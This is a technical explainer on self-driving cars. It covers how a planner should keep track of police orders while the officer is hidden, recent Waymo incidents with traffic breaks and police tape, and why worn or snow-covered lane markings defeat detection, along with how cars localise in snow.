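After 30 seconds the order has probably ended, but the car should still wait, because a 20% chance of a crash is far too high. Starting becomes the better choice only after about 89 seconds, when the car's belief that the order still stands falls below 1 in 101. This limit doesn't depend much on exactly how bad a crash is. If a wrong start were 1,000 times as bad as a needless second of waiting, the limit would rise to about 134 seconds, and at 10 times it would fall to 46. The limit depends more on the chance that the order ends in any given second. If that chance were 20%, the limit would drop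 from 89 seconds to 21.

A system that acts only on what it can currently see, by contrast, drops its probability for the order from 0.95 to roughly zero as soon as the lorry hides the officer. It then returns to the ordinary rules of the junction and goes if the light is green or the junction looks clear. The planner has to store the order separately, because a short memory inside the gesture recogniser isn't enough. The two-second window that Li and colleagues used, for example, would contain no image of the officer once a lorry had hidden her for two seconds.

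The running estimate should also change when new evidence arrives. If cars are still crossing from the side road, the officer is probably still holding this road back, and the belief should rise. If the lorry moves away and the place where the officer stood is empty, the belief should fall sharply. Suppose the detector misses an officer in plain view only 2% of the time, and the order ends when she leaves. An empty view after four seconds would then cut the belief from 0.77 to about 0.06. But if the lorry is still in the way, failing to detect the officer is no evidence that she has gone, because the car couldn't have detected her even if she were there. Software that records both cases as "no officer detected" loses this distinction.

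A school bus's order to stop has a much clearer ending. In the United States, the bus stops traffic with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and the order ends when the driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. Waymo's cars still sometimes moved off while the signals were active, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). So hidden officers can't be the only reason a car treats an order as over too early.

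By the same arithmetic, the car needs to be more certain of a go order than of a stop order before it obeys. If it is 95% sure that the officer has beckoned it through a red light, the 5% chance of error gives starting an expected loss of 5 units, compared with 0.95 for waiting. With these losses, the car needs to be more than 99% sure before it moves, so it should not start because of this gesture alone.

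Supporting evidence can make the car confident enough to go. Suppose the cross traffic is ten times as likely to be standing still if the officer has beckoned the car as if she hasn't. Seeing it stopped then raises the car's confidence that she beckoned from 95% to 99.5%, and the car should go. A planner of this kind would often hesitate at a first wave and respond to a second. Human drivers do this too, but an officer may be exasperated if every robotaxi does it.

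### Patrol cars and police tape

Police also give orders without using their hands. On a Californian freeway, one or more patrol cars may turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass while other workers clear debris or a crash further ahead. Hogan describes this practice, called a traffic break, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The first one he met confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car because an officer swerving with lights on obviously didn't want him to overtake.

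On Friday 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo encountered a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280, where the California Highway Patrol had closed lanes to clear debris. Potter reports the highway patrol's account in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The robotaxi approached the line of stopped cars near John Daly Boulevard and tried to find a way around. Several officers moved their cars to block it, and one swerved into the gap the robotaxi was heading for. The robotaxi then returned to the queue. The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, so the officers had improvised.

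Hogan, Potter and Rivers all say the car tried to pass, but their accounts differ in tone. Hogan wrote that it tried to "blow right by". Potter describes a video, filmed from the front row of traffic, in which the car edges towards an opening and then hesitates. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police closed that off too.

Gesture recognition could not have helped here, because the police gave the order through the position, movement and lights of their patrol cars, not with an arm or hand. The software may have failed to recognise the traffic break and planned a path round what looked like a few badly parked vehicles. Or it may have recognised the police cars but had no rule that a row of them closes the road, including the gaps between them. The video doesn't show which of these happened. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway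 lanes*, Waymo describes its two November recalls as standard steps in refining its technology and doesn't explain the manoeuvre. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways soon afterwards, mainly because they had entered roadworks.

Two weeks later, on 20 November, a Waymo with nobody on board came to police tape in Phoenix, where officers were investigating a crash that had seriously injured two people. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* gives conflicting accounts of what happened. The station, drawing on video and police information, reported that the car drove through the tape near 17th Avenue and Glendale Avenue and got stuck in the junction. In this version, an officer walked up and called Waymo's support line, and staff guided the car out remotely.

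According to Waymo, the event happened at 19th Avenue and Glendale, where its car was trying to turn right and had stopped near a police SUV. An officer then strung tape from a traffic pole to the SUV's rear bumper. The tape came off the bumper and fell to the ground in front of the car, and the car inched forward. The officer stepped in front of the car and signalled for it to stop, and it did. After the officer contacted Waymo, the car backed up and left by another street.

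If the station is right, the car either failed to detect the tape or detected it and drove on. If Waymo is right, the failure looks more like the one on 8 May, when the car moved while the officer was out of sight, even though the order to stop still applied. The tape only showed that the officer had closed the road, so the road was still closed when the tape fell and the car moved.

Waymo had finished its hand-signal update two weeks before the Phoenix incident. The incident is weak evidence about that update, since it began with tape rather than a hand signal and the car did stop when an officer signalled. But it suggests that a rule for remembering gestures is too narrow. The planner needs to store that police have closed a road, however they closed it, and require some evidence that they have reopened it.

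### When orders conflict

The Austin report mentions several officers at one junction. One may hold up a palm to the robotaxi while another waves, perhaps at the lane beside it. A new order from the same officer should replace her earlier one, but a wave from a different officer shouldn't automatically do so, because it may be meant for somebody else. If the car can't tell which order applies, it should obey the stop signal and wait for one of the officers to repeat her signal. This is safe at most junctions, but it is a poor choice if the car has stopped in the path of an ambulance.

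An order may also conflict with the limits of the car's system. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if police divert it onto a highway it isn't allowed to use. The question became practical in November, when Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States. Obeying would take the car outside its operational design domain, but refusing could block the diversion for everyone behind it. The least bad option is probably to stop before the slip road, where there is still room to turn off, and call for remote assistance.

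Hogan also raises the possibility that the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. The belief calculation can combine this doubt with doubt about the gesture. If the car is 95% sure that it has read a go signal correctly and 90% sure that the person has authority, it is only about 86% sure that it has a valid order. With the penalties used above, it should stay where it is unless other evidence supports the order.

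For a stop signal, the car can accept much weaker evidence of authority. A passer-by in ordinary clothes who runs into the road with both arms raised may have seen a crash round the bend, and stopping for her will usually delay the car by only a few seconds. But people could easily trap a robotaxi that stops for every raised hand, possibly with a passenger inside. A sensible compromise is to stop first, then ask for remote assistance if the person has no visible authority and there seems to be no reason for the order.

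### Waiting for an order that never comes

A car that never moves without an explicit go signal will sometimes wait forever. The officer may leave without waving to anyone once the traffic lights are working again. She may wave while a van blocks the car's view, or assume that the car will follow the one in front. The car therefore has to use other evidence that a stop order has ended, such as an empty spot where the officer stood, or traffic on every road obeying the lights again.

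A fixed time limit is a poor substitute because it would end the order after, say, 30 seconds whether or not anything had changed. That is too early at a long traffic hold and too late when the officer has visibly gone. The 89 seconds in the example above would be no better as a limit, since it depends on the invented 5% chance per second. That calculation also treats every second of waiting as equally harmful. In practice, each second does more harm as the queue grows, and the harm can be severe if a fire engine joins it.

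When the car has waited a long time and still can't see the officer, it should ask a remote assistant for help rather than move off just because its belief has dropped below a threshold. But the assistant usually watches images from the car's own cameras, so if a lorry is blocking the car's view of the officer, the assistant can't see her either. The officer can call the company herself, as one did in Phoenix, but she then has to stop directing the other traffic.

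## Why do worn or snow-covered lane markings defeat lane detection?

Self-driving cars fail to detect worn or snow-covered lane lines because the camera images contain too little evidence of them. A worn line may be too faint for a camera to detect even on a clear day, and snow can hide a line for weeks. Road crews can repaint a worn line, but new paint doesn't help while snow covers it.

### From pixels to a lane

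A camera-based lane detector takes an image of the road and outputs the position of each lane line. Older programs searched the image for narrow strips that were brighter than the road on either side, fitted lines through them, and discarded any that were unlikely to be lane lines. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 example that checked the angle of each candidate line and compared it with earlier frames.

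Newer detectors are neural networks trained on images in which the lines are already marked. Some classify each pixel as part of a line or not. Others, such as UFLD, divide the image into horizontal rows and find the point where the line crosses each row. Software can then join the points into a smooth curve and project it onto the road surface, which gives the planner a lane measured in metres.

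All these methods depend on contrast between the line and the road, and on some continuity along the line. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which sets the national rules for US road markings, recommends 10-foot (3-metre) dashes with 30-foot gaps in *Part 3 Markings* (2023), so even a new broken line is three-quarters bare road.

A lane-detection network fills gaps in the markings using the dashes it can detect and the lane shapes it learned in training, which usually curve gently and keep the same width. This works well when one or two dashes are missing. When all of them are missing, the network may output a plausible lane based only on those learned shapes, and the planner can't distinguish it from a real detection unless the network also outputs an estimate of its uncertainty.

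Lines are also very thin in the image. In the images that Gamerdinger and colleagues used, which are 1,920 pixels wide and cover 110 degrees, a 4-inch (10 cm) line is about seven pixels wide at 10 metres. At 30 metres it is two pixels wide, while a 6-inch line is more than three. Wear that breaks up the edges of the paint can easily remove a two-pixel line from the image.

### Fading by day and by night

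The National Center for Rural Road Safety's *Statement on FHWA New Rule on Retroreflectivity for Pavement Markings* (2022) lists traffic, ultraviolet light and snow ploughing as causes of wear. By day, wear mainly reduces the contrast between the paint and the road. If fresh white paint reflects 50% of the light that hits it and dark asphalt reflects 10%, the line is five times as bright as the road. On pale concrete that reflects 30%, the same line is less than twice as bright as the road, and it nearly disappears once the worn paint reflects only 35%. FHWA therefore allows road crews to add black markings beside the white ones on pale surfaces.

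At night, a line's visibility depends on its retroreflectivity, which is how strongly it reflects headlamp light back towards the car. Tiny glass beads in the paint provide most of this reflection, and traffic gradually knocks them out. A line with a retroreflectivity of 50 millicandelas per square metre per lux (mcd/m²/lx) has a brightness of 50 millicandelas per square metre when the headlamps light it with one lux.

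The measurement is designed around a human driver. FHWA's specified angles correspond to a line 30 metres ahead, with headlamps 65 cm and eyes 1.2 metres above the road. The beads reflect most of the light back towards the headlamps, so a camera on a robotaxi's roof probably receives less of it than a driver's eyes would. A line that meets the standard may therefore be dimmer in the camera's images than the measured value suggests.

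FHWA's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2022) gave road agencies until September 2026 to adopt a method for keeping the retroreflectivity of lines at 50 mcd/m²/lx or more on roads with speed limits of at least 35 mph (56 km/h). FHWA recommends 100 mcd/m²/lx where the limit is 70 mph or more. Agencies may exclude roads that carry fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day, lines that street lighting makes visible enough, and the dotted lines that guide traffic through junctions. The rule therefore doesn't cover many city streets where robotaxis operate.

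Agencies must adopt a maintenance method by the deadline, but they have no deadline for replacing lines that are already too dim. FHWA based the levels on the needs of older drivers, with an average age of 62, though it expects automated vehicles to benefit too. A group of vendors wanted 175 mcd/m²/lx on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or more. FHWA had once proposed 250 for some fast two-lane roads, but state officials objected that crews could not maintain that level with existing technology. FHWA revised its marking manual in March 2026, but its *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* lists no technical correction to the retroreflectivity levels.

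### What does a camera need from a line?

Researchers began to study this problem only after lane-keeping cameras had reached ordinary cars. An early test, *Effects of Pavement Marking Characteristics on Machine Vision Technology*, examined the width, colour and retroreflectivity of lines, including wet ones. Its sponsor was Potters Industries, which sells glass beads for road markings and so had an interest in the result. The National Cooperative Highway Research Program, which state transport departments run together, then commissioned project 20-102(06) from the Texas A&M Transportation Institute. According to Roads & Bridges' *A clear line of sight*, the project aimed to work out which properties a line needs for machines to detect it reliably.

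In *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024) continued this work on a closed course and on public roads in Texas and Minnesota, using Ford, Tesla and Toyota cars and a separate Mobileye camera. They measured, among other things, the system's confidence that it had detected a line and the distance at which it lost the line. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second, so if its camera can follow a line for only 30 metres, the car has about one second's warning of a bend.

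The official advice is still modest. FHWA says 6-inch lines can help driving automation as well as human drivers, but its standard also permits 4-inch lines. Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026) lists contrast markings on pale surfaces and evenly spaced broken lines among its measures. The evidence for both seems thin, as a review before the Minnesota tests found too little research on contrast markings and broken-line patterns, according to MnDOT's *Pavement Markings to Support Automated Vehicles* (2025). The cars in those tests relied mainly on cameras, so the results apply less directly to a robotaxi, which can also use lidar and a stored map.

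### Lines that mark nothing

A detector can also find a line where no lane boundary exists. When a road crew grinds off old paint, the scar has a different texture from the surrounding road and may shine in low sun. Tar seams are long and narrow like lane lines, and often run in the same direction. They are black when dry but can reflect more light than the asphalt when wet. Tyre ruts fill with water, which reflects the sky in two bright parallel strips.

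A network can reject some false markings, such as a tar seam that crosses the road at an angle, because they don't fit the usual shape of a lane. But if a crew has moved the lanes a metre to one side, the old line still has the right shape, and it may be brighter than the worn line that replaced it.

A false line can be more dangerous than a missing one. If the detector reports no line, the car can slow down or rely on other evidence, but it may follow a clear false line into the wrong lane. FHWA requires agencies to remove misleading old markings as soon as practicable. Until then, crews may cover them with non-reflective tape that is roughly the colour of the road.

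### Paint under snow

Snow on the road hides the paint from all the car's sensors. Lidar pulses reflect off the surface of the snow, and automotive radar can't detect a thin coat of paint even on a dry road. Snow also creates false lines, because tyres leave dark parallel tracks and ploughs can leave a long, straight, high-contrast edge in the middle of a lane.

Lane markings can stay damaged after the snow melts because ploughs scrape away paint and reflective beads. State highway officials told FHWA that crews can't repaint in the cold, and that another storm could strip the new paint anyway. FHWA therefore treats an agency as compliant if it takes reasonable steps to restore lines damaged by snow clearance. In snowy states, lane markings may be faintest in early spring, even on clear days.

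Lane-detection researchers have had few snowy images to work with. Gamerdinger and colleagues report that TuSimple and CULane, two widely used benchmarks, lack snow. BDD100K and TTLane contain a few images of falling snow but none of snow-covered roads. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore no evidence that a detector works in winter.

To fill the gap, the researchers used a driving simulator to generate 80,000 frames of rural German roads in summer and under three levels of snow. In light snow the lines are still visible, and in heavy snow both the lines and the asphalt disappear. They trained three detectors on summer images alone and tested them on snowy ones. The accuracy scores below are the share of line points that a detector placed within 5 pixels of the correct position. The last column gives the scores for the same detectors when trained on winter images instead.

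| Detector | Summer | Light snow | Heavy snow | Heavy snow, winter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 92% | 56% | 4% | 75% |
| RESA | 92% | 55% | 4% | 74% |
| UFLD | 82% | 63% | 62% | 64% |

UFLD scored almost the same in light and heavy snow, although heavy snow left no lines to detect. Gamerdinger and colleagues explain that the simulated roads always have two lanes of a fixed width, so the network could learn this layout in summer and reproduce it in snow. Guessing from a learned layout could go badly wrong where a real road gains a turning lane.

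The winter-trained detectors must also have inferred the hidden lines from other clues, such as the banks of snow beside the road. Their lines were close to the true ones in the image but less accurate when measured in three dimensions. SCNN's 3D accuracy in heavy snow was only 28% after winter training, apparently with a tolerance of 10 cm. SCNN still scored 0.98 out of 1 on the researchers' own safety metric, because the sideways errors were small and the simulated car was going only 50 km/h.

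These figures need some caution because they come from a simulator and some of them are inconsistent. Summer-trained SCNN scored 56% in light snow but reportedly only 4% across all three snow levels combined. If each level supplied a third of the frames, as the dataset description implies, the combined score should have been at least 19%. The collapse in heavy snow is easier to believe, since it occurred in two of the three detectors and the lines are invisible there.

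The same researchers also tried detecting the white posts beside German rural roads and calculating the lane lines from them. Two camera-based detectors trained in summer found no posts in the snow, because they had learned to find white posts against green surroundings. A lidar-based detector with the same summer training reached a three-dimensional accuracy of 74% in heavy snow. Lidar measures the shape of a post, which doesn't depend on the colour of the background.

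### Flakes in the air

Falling snow degrades sensor data even when the road is clear. Flakes close to a camera appear as blurred streaks, and more distant ones reduce contrast much as fog does. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) notes that software for removing snow from images works similarly to software for removing haze. When Gamerdinger and colleagues added artificial flakes to their images and training data, SCNN's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% in medium snow and was 75% in heavy snow. Real snowfall may be harder to handle, because flakes also land on the lens.

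Snow causes a different problem for lidar, because a flake can reflect a laser pulse and produce a point in mid-air where there is no obstacle. A car that treated every such point as an obstacle would keep braking. Flakes in the air affect radar much less, because radar's wavelength is about 4 millimetres, thousands of times longer than lidar's. But radar measures shapes too coarsely to replace lidar, and wet snow on its cover can absorb the signal.

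Software can delete many of the false lidar points. In 2018, Charron and colleagues published a filter called dynamic radius outlier removal (DROR), which *LiSnowNet* (2022) describes. It relies on the fact that a flake usually produces an isolated point, while a wall or a car produces a dense group of them. For each lidar scan, the filter does the following:

1. It arranges the points in a k-d tree, an index that makes it quick to find the points near any given point.
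2. It sets a search radius around each point, which increases with the point's distance from the lidar.
3. It counts the other points within that radius.
4. It deletes the point if it has too few neighbours.

The filter's radius has to increase with distance because the laser beams spread apart. If a lidar takes a measurement every 0.2 degrees, neighbouring points along a scan line on a wall facing the car are 3.5 cm apart at 10 metres and 17.5 cm apart at 50 metres. A fixed radius of 10 cm would include four neighbours at 10 metres and none at 50, so the filter would delete the far wall as if it were snow. A radius of three times the spacing includes up to six neighbours at either distance.

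The filter still deletes real objects. A post 12 cm wide at 50 metres returns at most one or two points on each scan line. If the scan lines are one degree apart, the next points on the post are 87 cm above or below, outside the search radius of about 52 cm, so the filter removes the post as if it were a few snowflakes. *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) says more generally that such filters, including DROR, delete more points at greater distances and so shorten the lidar's useful range. This loss matters particularly in snow, when posts and poles may be the best remaining evidence of where the road is.

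Flakes usually return a weaker pulse than solid objects, so a later filter, low-intensity outlier removal (LIOR), combines the strength of a return with a neighbour count, as *Multi-Echo Denoising in Adverse Weather* (2023) explains. Another filter, DDIOR, also adjusts for distance. *DMNR* (2023) reports that DDIOR is slightly more precise than an earlier distance-based filter but still loses real detail. In very heavy snow, filters may instead leave flakes in the data, because the flakes can be close enough together to count as each other's neighbours. *DSOR* (2021) reports that methods based on clustering fail at high snowfall rates.

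Filters must also be fast. *LiSnowNet* gives the example of a lidar that produces about 100,000 points ten times a second, so a filter has a tenth of a second to process each scan. *LiSnowNet* converts the points into an image, cleans it with a neural network, and reports that this is orders of magnitude faster than DROR.

### Ice and dirt on the sensor

Slush, road salt and ice can cover a camera lens or lidar window for many minutes, whereas a falling snowflake blocks the view for a fraction of a second. No filter can recover the light that a covered lens or window blocks. Heaters behind the window melt ice and keep fresh snow from sticking. Nozzles spray washer fluid to loosen salt and dirt, and a wiper or a jet of air then clears the liquid.

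Camera heaters and washers have limits. A heater may not keep up with freezing spray at motorway speed, and it can bake dirt onto the glass. Washer fluid can run out on a long drive through slush, or freeze if it contains too little antifreeze. Cleaning also briefly blocks or blurs the view, so the car should avoid cleaning neighbouring cameras at the same time.

The software needs to detect when a sensor is dirty. One sign is a smear that stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves. A car can also compare cameras with overlapping views, or check whether lidar has detected an object that is missing from the image. Without such checks, ice on the camera that hides the lane line produces the same output as a road with no line, and the car may keep using the blocked camera instead of cleaning it.

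## How can a car hold its course when it cannot see the lines?

A self-driving car can stay in a lane whose lines it can't detect if its map shows where the lane is and it can measure its own position accurately enough. A car 2.0 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side.

The localisation error can take up only part of that space, because the map and the car's steering have errors too. Suppose the map places the lane 0.1 metres too far left, and the car strays up to 0.2 metres from its planned path. If both errors shift the car the same way, only 0.5 metres remain for the localisation error. On snow the car may stray further, because its tyres grip less when it steers back.

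The typical error must also be much smaller than the space available, because some errors will be larger. The map-matching method HDMI-Loc, for example, had a median error of 0.3 metres. If all the error were sideways and followed a bell curve, the car would be more than 0.8 metres off centre about 7% of the time. The true share would be lower, since part of the error is along the road, where a car has more room.

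### Satellites and gyroscopes

An ordinary satellite receiver isn't accurate enough to keep a car in its lane. The US government's GPS website gives a typical smartphone error of 4.9 metres under open sky, more than the width of a lane. Real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning cuts the error to about 2 centimetres in good conditions. A fixed receiver at a known location transmits data that let the car cancel most of the errors in the satellite signals. The car's receiver measures the phase of the radio wave, which repeats about every 19 centimetres, as well as the much coarser timing code that the wave carries.

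Falling snow hardly affects these signals, but tall buildings and tunnels still interrupt them. The car can bridge a short gap with gyroscopes and wheel-speed sensors. But if its heading is half a degree wrong when the signal disappears, it will be 0.44 metres off its line after 50 metres, nearly all of the 0.5 metres left for localisation error. Wheels that spin on ice also make the car overestimate how far it has travelled. In a city, the car therefore needs landmarks to correct its estimated position.

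### Landmarks above the snow

To match a lidar scan to the stored map, the software first roughly estimates the car's position and heading from where it was a moment ago and how it has moved since. It then tries the scan at many nearby positions and angles and scores how well the points fit the map at each one. The best fit becomes the new estimate.

Whether a car can use a laser map to find its position in snow depends on what the map stores. *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps* (Levinson and Thrun, 2010) used a map of how strongly each patch of road reflected the laser, which made paint stand out from asphalt. The typical error in position was about 10 centimetres, but snow hides this pattern just as it hides the paint from a camera. *Fast LIDAR Localization Using Multiresolution Gaussian Mixture Maps* (Wolcott and Eustice, 2015) instead stored the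 heights of the surfaces in each small square of the map, and reported that this method kept working in snowy weather.

Snow also changes the shape of a street. Unlike a building, a snowbank does not keep the same edges all year, as Mark Schmelzle, an engineer at the shuttle company May Mobility, explains in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026). Suppose 80% of the lidar points fall on walls that match the map, and 20% fall on a snowbank half a metre in front of a mapped wall. Software that averaged the mismatches would place the car 0.1 metres too far to one side. Better software gives little weight to points that fit badly, so the snowbank has little effect on the car's estimated position, provided enough unchanged surfaces are in view.

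Researchers can test these methods on recordings of real winter drives. The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC; Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) contains 7,000 labelled frames from winter drives around Waterloo, Ontario. Its labels mark objects such as vehicles and pedestrians, so it mainly tests object detection. *Boreas* (Burnett, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) is better suited to localisation. The researchers drove the same route in Toronto repeatedly for a year, in sun, rain and snow, and recorded the car's position with a high-grade satellite and inertial system. Other researchers can build a map from one drive and test a method on another.

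*Are We Ready for Radar to Replace Lidar in All-Weather Mapping and Localization?* (Burnett, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared how accurately radar and lidar can locate a car on a map. Lidar was more accurate even during a snowstorm, although the researchers had expected radar to do better in bad weather. Lidar's errors were a few centimetres, and radar's were around ten centimetres or less. The researchers concluded that earlier work had probably exaggerated how much moderate rain and snow disturb lidar localisation. Snowflakes add stray points to a lidar scan, but thousands of good points remain to match against the map.

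Their route had plenty of landmarks, but on a straight road between snow-covered fields, lidar may detect little except the occasional post. Satellite positioning works best there because nothing blocks the sky, so a car that combines the two should hold its course on more roads than a car that uses only one.

Driving reliably in daily service is harder than achieving a low error on a recorded route. Schmelzle rides in May Mobility's vans in Eden Prairie, Minnesota, and takes control when he isn't sure a van can drive safely by itself. He told the Minnesota Star Tribune that he usually did so because the van had trouble working out exactly where it was. He didn't say how often this happened in snow.

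### Radar above and below the road

Radar is still a useful backup when ice or very heavy snow blocks the lidar. In *Radar Teach and Repeat* (2024), Qiao, Krawciw and colleagues drove an off-road robot along several routes by hand. The robot then repeated the routes using only a spinning radar and a gyroscope, covering a total of 11.8 kilometres without human intervention.

The robot's typical sideways error was 5.6 centimetres on the easiest route and 12.1 centimetres on the hardest. The largest errors were almost four times as large, at 21.7 and 43.8 centimetres. Even the largest would fit within the 0.8 metres, but only just within the 0.5 metres left after allowing for map and steering errors. The second comparison is slightly too harsh because the robot's figures include steering errors. On the other hand, a robotaxi drives much faster.

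Radar can also detect underground landmarks, which snow does not hide. Cornick, Koechling and colleagues (2016), in *Localizing Ground Penetrating RADAR*, mounted a flat radar array underneath a vehicle. It sent low-frequency radio waves into the ground, where pipes, rocks, roots and changes in the soil reflected some of the energy in a pattern that differs from place to place. To locate the vehicle, software compared this pattern 126 times a second with a map made on an earlier drive. On a highway, at speeds of up to 100 km/h, the typical sideways error was 4.3 centimetres.

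Ort, Gilitschenski and Rus (2020), in *Autonomous Navigation in Inclement Weather Based on a Localizing Ground Penetrating Radar*, used ground-penetrating radar to steer a car without cameras or lidar. They collected more than 17 kilometres of test data in different weather, driving slowly on a closed road. According to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where they worked, the average error in snow was within about 2.5 centimetres of the error in clear weather. The average error was larger in rain, at about 14 centimetres, because water soaks into the soil and changes how it reflects radio waves, and a thaw might well have the same effect.

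The researchers followed this in 2021 with *GROUNDED*, an open dataset of 108 drives totalling 450 kilometres, because few other laboratories could obtain the radar. The method has not become standard on robotaxis, and Waymo's current cars carry only cameras, lidar and ordinary radar. An operator would have to survey the ground under every lane and repeat the survey wherever a utility company lays a new pipe. The Toronto results also weaken the case for adding another sensor, because they suggest that lidar can cope with a good deal of snow.

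### Tyre tracks and the cars ahead

A car can also look for the path that other drivers have made. In *Drivable Path Detection Using CNN Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving in the Snow*, Rawashdeh, Bos and Abu-Alrub (2021) trained a neural network to mark the drivable path on snowy roads. The network processes camera, lidar and radar data in separate branches and then combines them. If the camera image is almost entirely white, lidar may still detect the raised edge of the road. The researchers drew the correct paths by hand on images from DENSE, a European dataset of driving in bad weather.

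A network of this kind learns from people's judgement of where a car could go, and researchers usually score it by how well the area it marks overlaps with the area people marked. That score doesn't measure how far the car would be from the best path, so it can't be compared with the 0.8 metres.

Tracks can also be misleading. Ruts may lead into a driveway, or to a ditch where another car slid off the road. Fresh snow fills them in, and ploughs remove them.

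Vehicles ahead provide more up-to-date evidence. The car can measure how far each one is from the mapped centre of its lane, then average over several vehicles to reduce the effect of individual driving habits. A single vehicle is poor evidence because its driver may be about to turn off or change lanes. An error of half a degree in the car's own heading shifts the measured position of a vehicle 30 metres ahead by 0.26 metres.

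### Drivers make new lanes

Even the most accurate localisation can't show whether anybody is still using the mapped lane. Fortune reported in February 2016 that Ford planned to deal with hidden lines by making 3D maps of the roads in advance. Ryan Eustice, who was working with Ford on its snow tests, pointed out that human drivers make their own paths when they can't see the lines. He called it "really hard" to teach a car to follow those paths.

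Suppose a plough has left a snowbank across the right-hand metre of a lane, and the drivers in that lane have moved a metre to the left. A robotaxi in the centre of the mapped lane would overlap the snowbank by 0.2 metres. If it moved over with the traffic, it would clear the snowbank by 0.8 metres but extend 0.2 metres over the hidden line on its left. Better localisation can't solve this, because the car has already located itself exactly in the mapped lane.

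The snowbank is an obstacle, so the car cannot follow the mapped centre. How far left it should move depends on the lane beside it. The table gives the gaps in metres, assuming the neighbouring car is also 2.0 metres wide and drives in the centre of its lane.

| Position of the robotaxi | Gap to the snowbank | Gap to a neighbour in its mapped lane | Gap to a neighbour who has also moved 1 m left |
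|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped centre | −0.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Half a metre to the left | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| One metre to the left | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

If the neighbouring traffic has also moved over, the robotaxi should move the full metre. If it hasn't, moving that far leaves a gap of only 0.6 metres, which is uncomfortable beside a lorry and dangerous if the neighbouring lane carries oncoming traffic. The car should then move about half a metre and slow down.

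The planner can estimate from the vehicles it observes whether traffic has shifted from the mapped lanes. Suppose it starts with a 30% chance that the neighbouring traffic has moved a metre to the left. Drivers don't keep exactly to the centre of their lane, so assume their positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. A car then passes 0.9 metres to the left of the mapped centre. That position is about 12 times as likely if the traffic has moved as if it hasn't, so the probability rises from 30% to 84%.

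A second car at 0.7 metres would raise it to 95%, while one on the mapped centre would reduce it to 19%. These figures assume the drivers are independent, but the second may simply be following the first one's tracks. The planner should therefore give less weight to a line of cars than to the same number of cars arriving separately.

Averaging the mapped lane and the observed one can go badly wrong. In deep snow, drivers often form fewer lanes than are painted. On a road with three mapped lanes, centred 1.8, 5.4 and 9.0 metres from the right-hand edge, they might form two, centred at 3.0 and 7.8 metres. A robotaxi in the middle of the mapped middle lane would then be driving exactly between the two lines of traffic, with 0.4 metres on each side. Averaging its mapped lane with the right-hand line of traffic would put it at 4.2 metres, where it would overlap with the cars on its right. The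 planner has to choose one of the two lines and merge into it.

The traffic rules and the stop line stay the same when drivers shift away from the mapped lanes, even though nobody can see the stop line. If the mapped right-hand lane is for right turns only, a driver at 3.0 metres may still be going straight on, so the map no longer shows which movements to expect from each line of cars. The planner therefore needs to keep the map's rules for the junction but not rely on its exact lane positions.

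Partly ploughed roads may be harder to follow than evenly snow-covered ones because the usable width keeps changing. In Westword's *Will Denver’s Snowless Winter Affect Waymo’s Rollout?*, Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, says that cars must rely on maps and surrounding vehicles when snow covers the lanes. She adds that they struggle with inconsistent ploughing because they have trouble with subtle cues such as kerb edges and snowbanks.

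Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver*, a company blog post from October 2025, claims that its system draws inferences from other road users and adapts to blocked roads and changing surfaces. The post gives no measurements of how well the cars follow a line of traffic that has left the mapped lane. Waymo also says that each car collects data on road conditions and shares it with the rest of the city's fleet. Shared driving paths could show a robotaxi where traffic ran an hour earlier, even if the street is now empty. But if many of those paths came from other robotaxis, one car's mistake could look like a well-used lane.

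Even a car that has chosen the right path can slide off it on ice. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, typical of ice, a car can't take a bend with a radius of 100 metres at more than about 36 km/h. On dry asphalt, with a coefficient of 0.8, the limit is about 100 km/h. Zhu says black ice is nearly invisible even to advanced sensors. Waymo says its cars measure the grip under each wheel, but this can detect ice only once a wheel is on it. A warning from another car that crossed the same patch a few minutes earlier would be more useful.

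### The winter of 2025–26

Robotaxi companies mostly spent this winter testing in snow with people at the wheel. Waymo claimed to have driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions over the years, in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. That is little experience for a company whose fleet drives millions of miles a week, and it covers conditions ranging from a light dusting to slush and ice.

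In Minneapolis, Waymo's cars were collecting data with drivers on board. May Mobility already carried passengers in nearby Eden Prairie, where its vans drove themselves about 60% of the time. Humans did all the driving during a snowstorm on 9 December. They also did so on very cold days, because the sensors weren't rated for use below 0°F (−18°C), according to the Minnesota Star Tribune.

Denver was supposed to give Waymo more practice in snow, but the city had its warmest and driest winter in nearly a century. By early March, about a dozen Waymo vehicles had spent five months mapping the city under human supervision and had encountered hardly any snow. Waymo's spokesperson told Westword that this mattered little, because what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet. That is plausible for learning to recognise slush or snowflakes, but less so for learning how a particular city ploughs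 its streets. Waymo told PhillyVoice that it was learning how each city responds to snow (*Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*, 2026).

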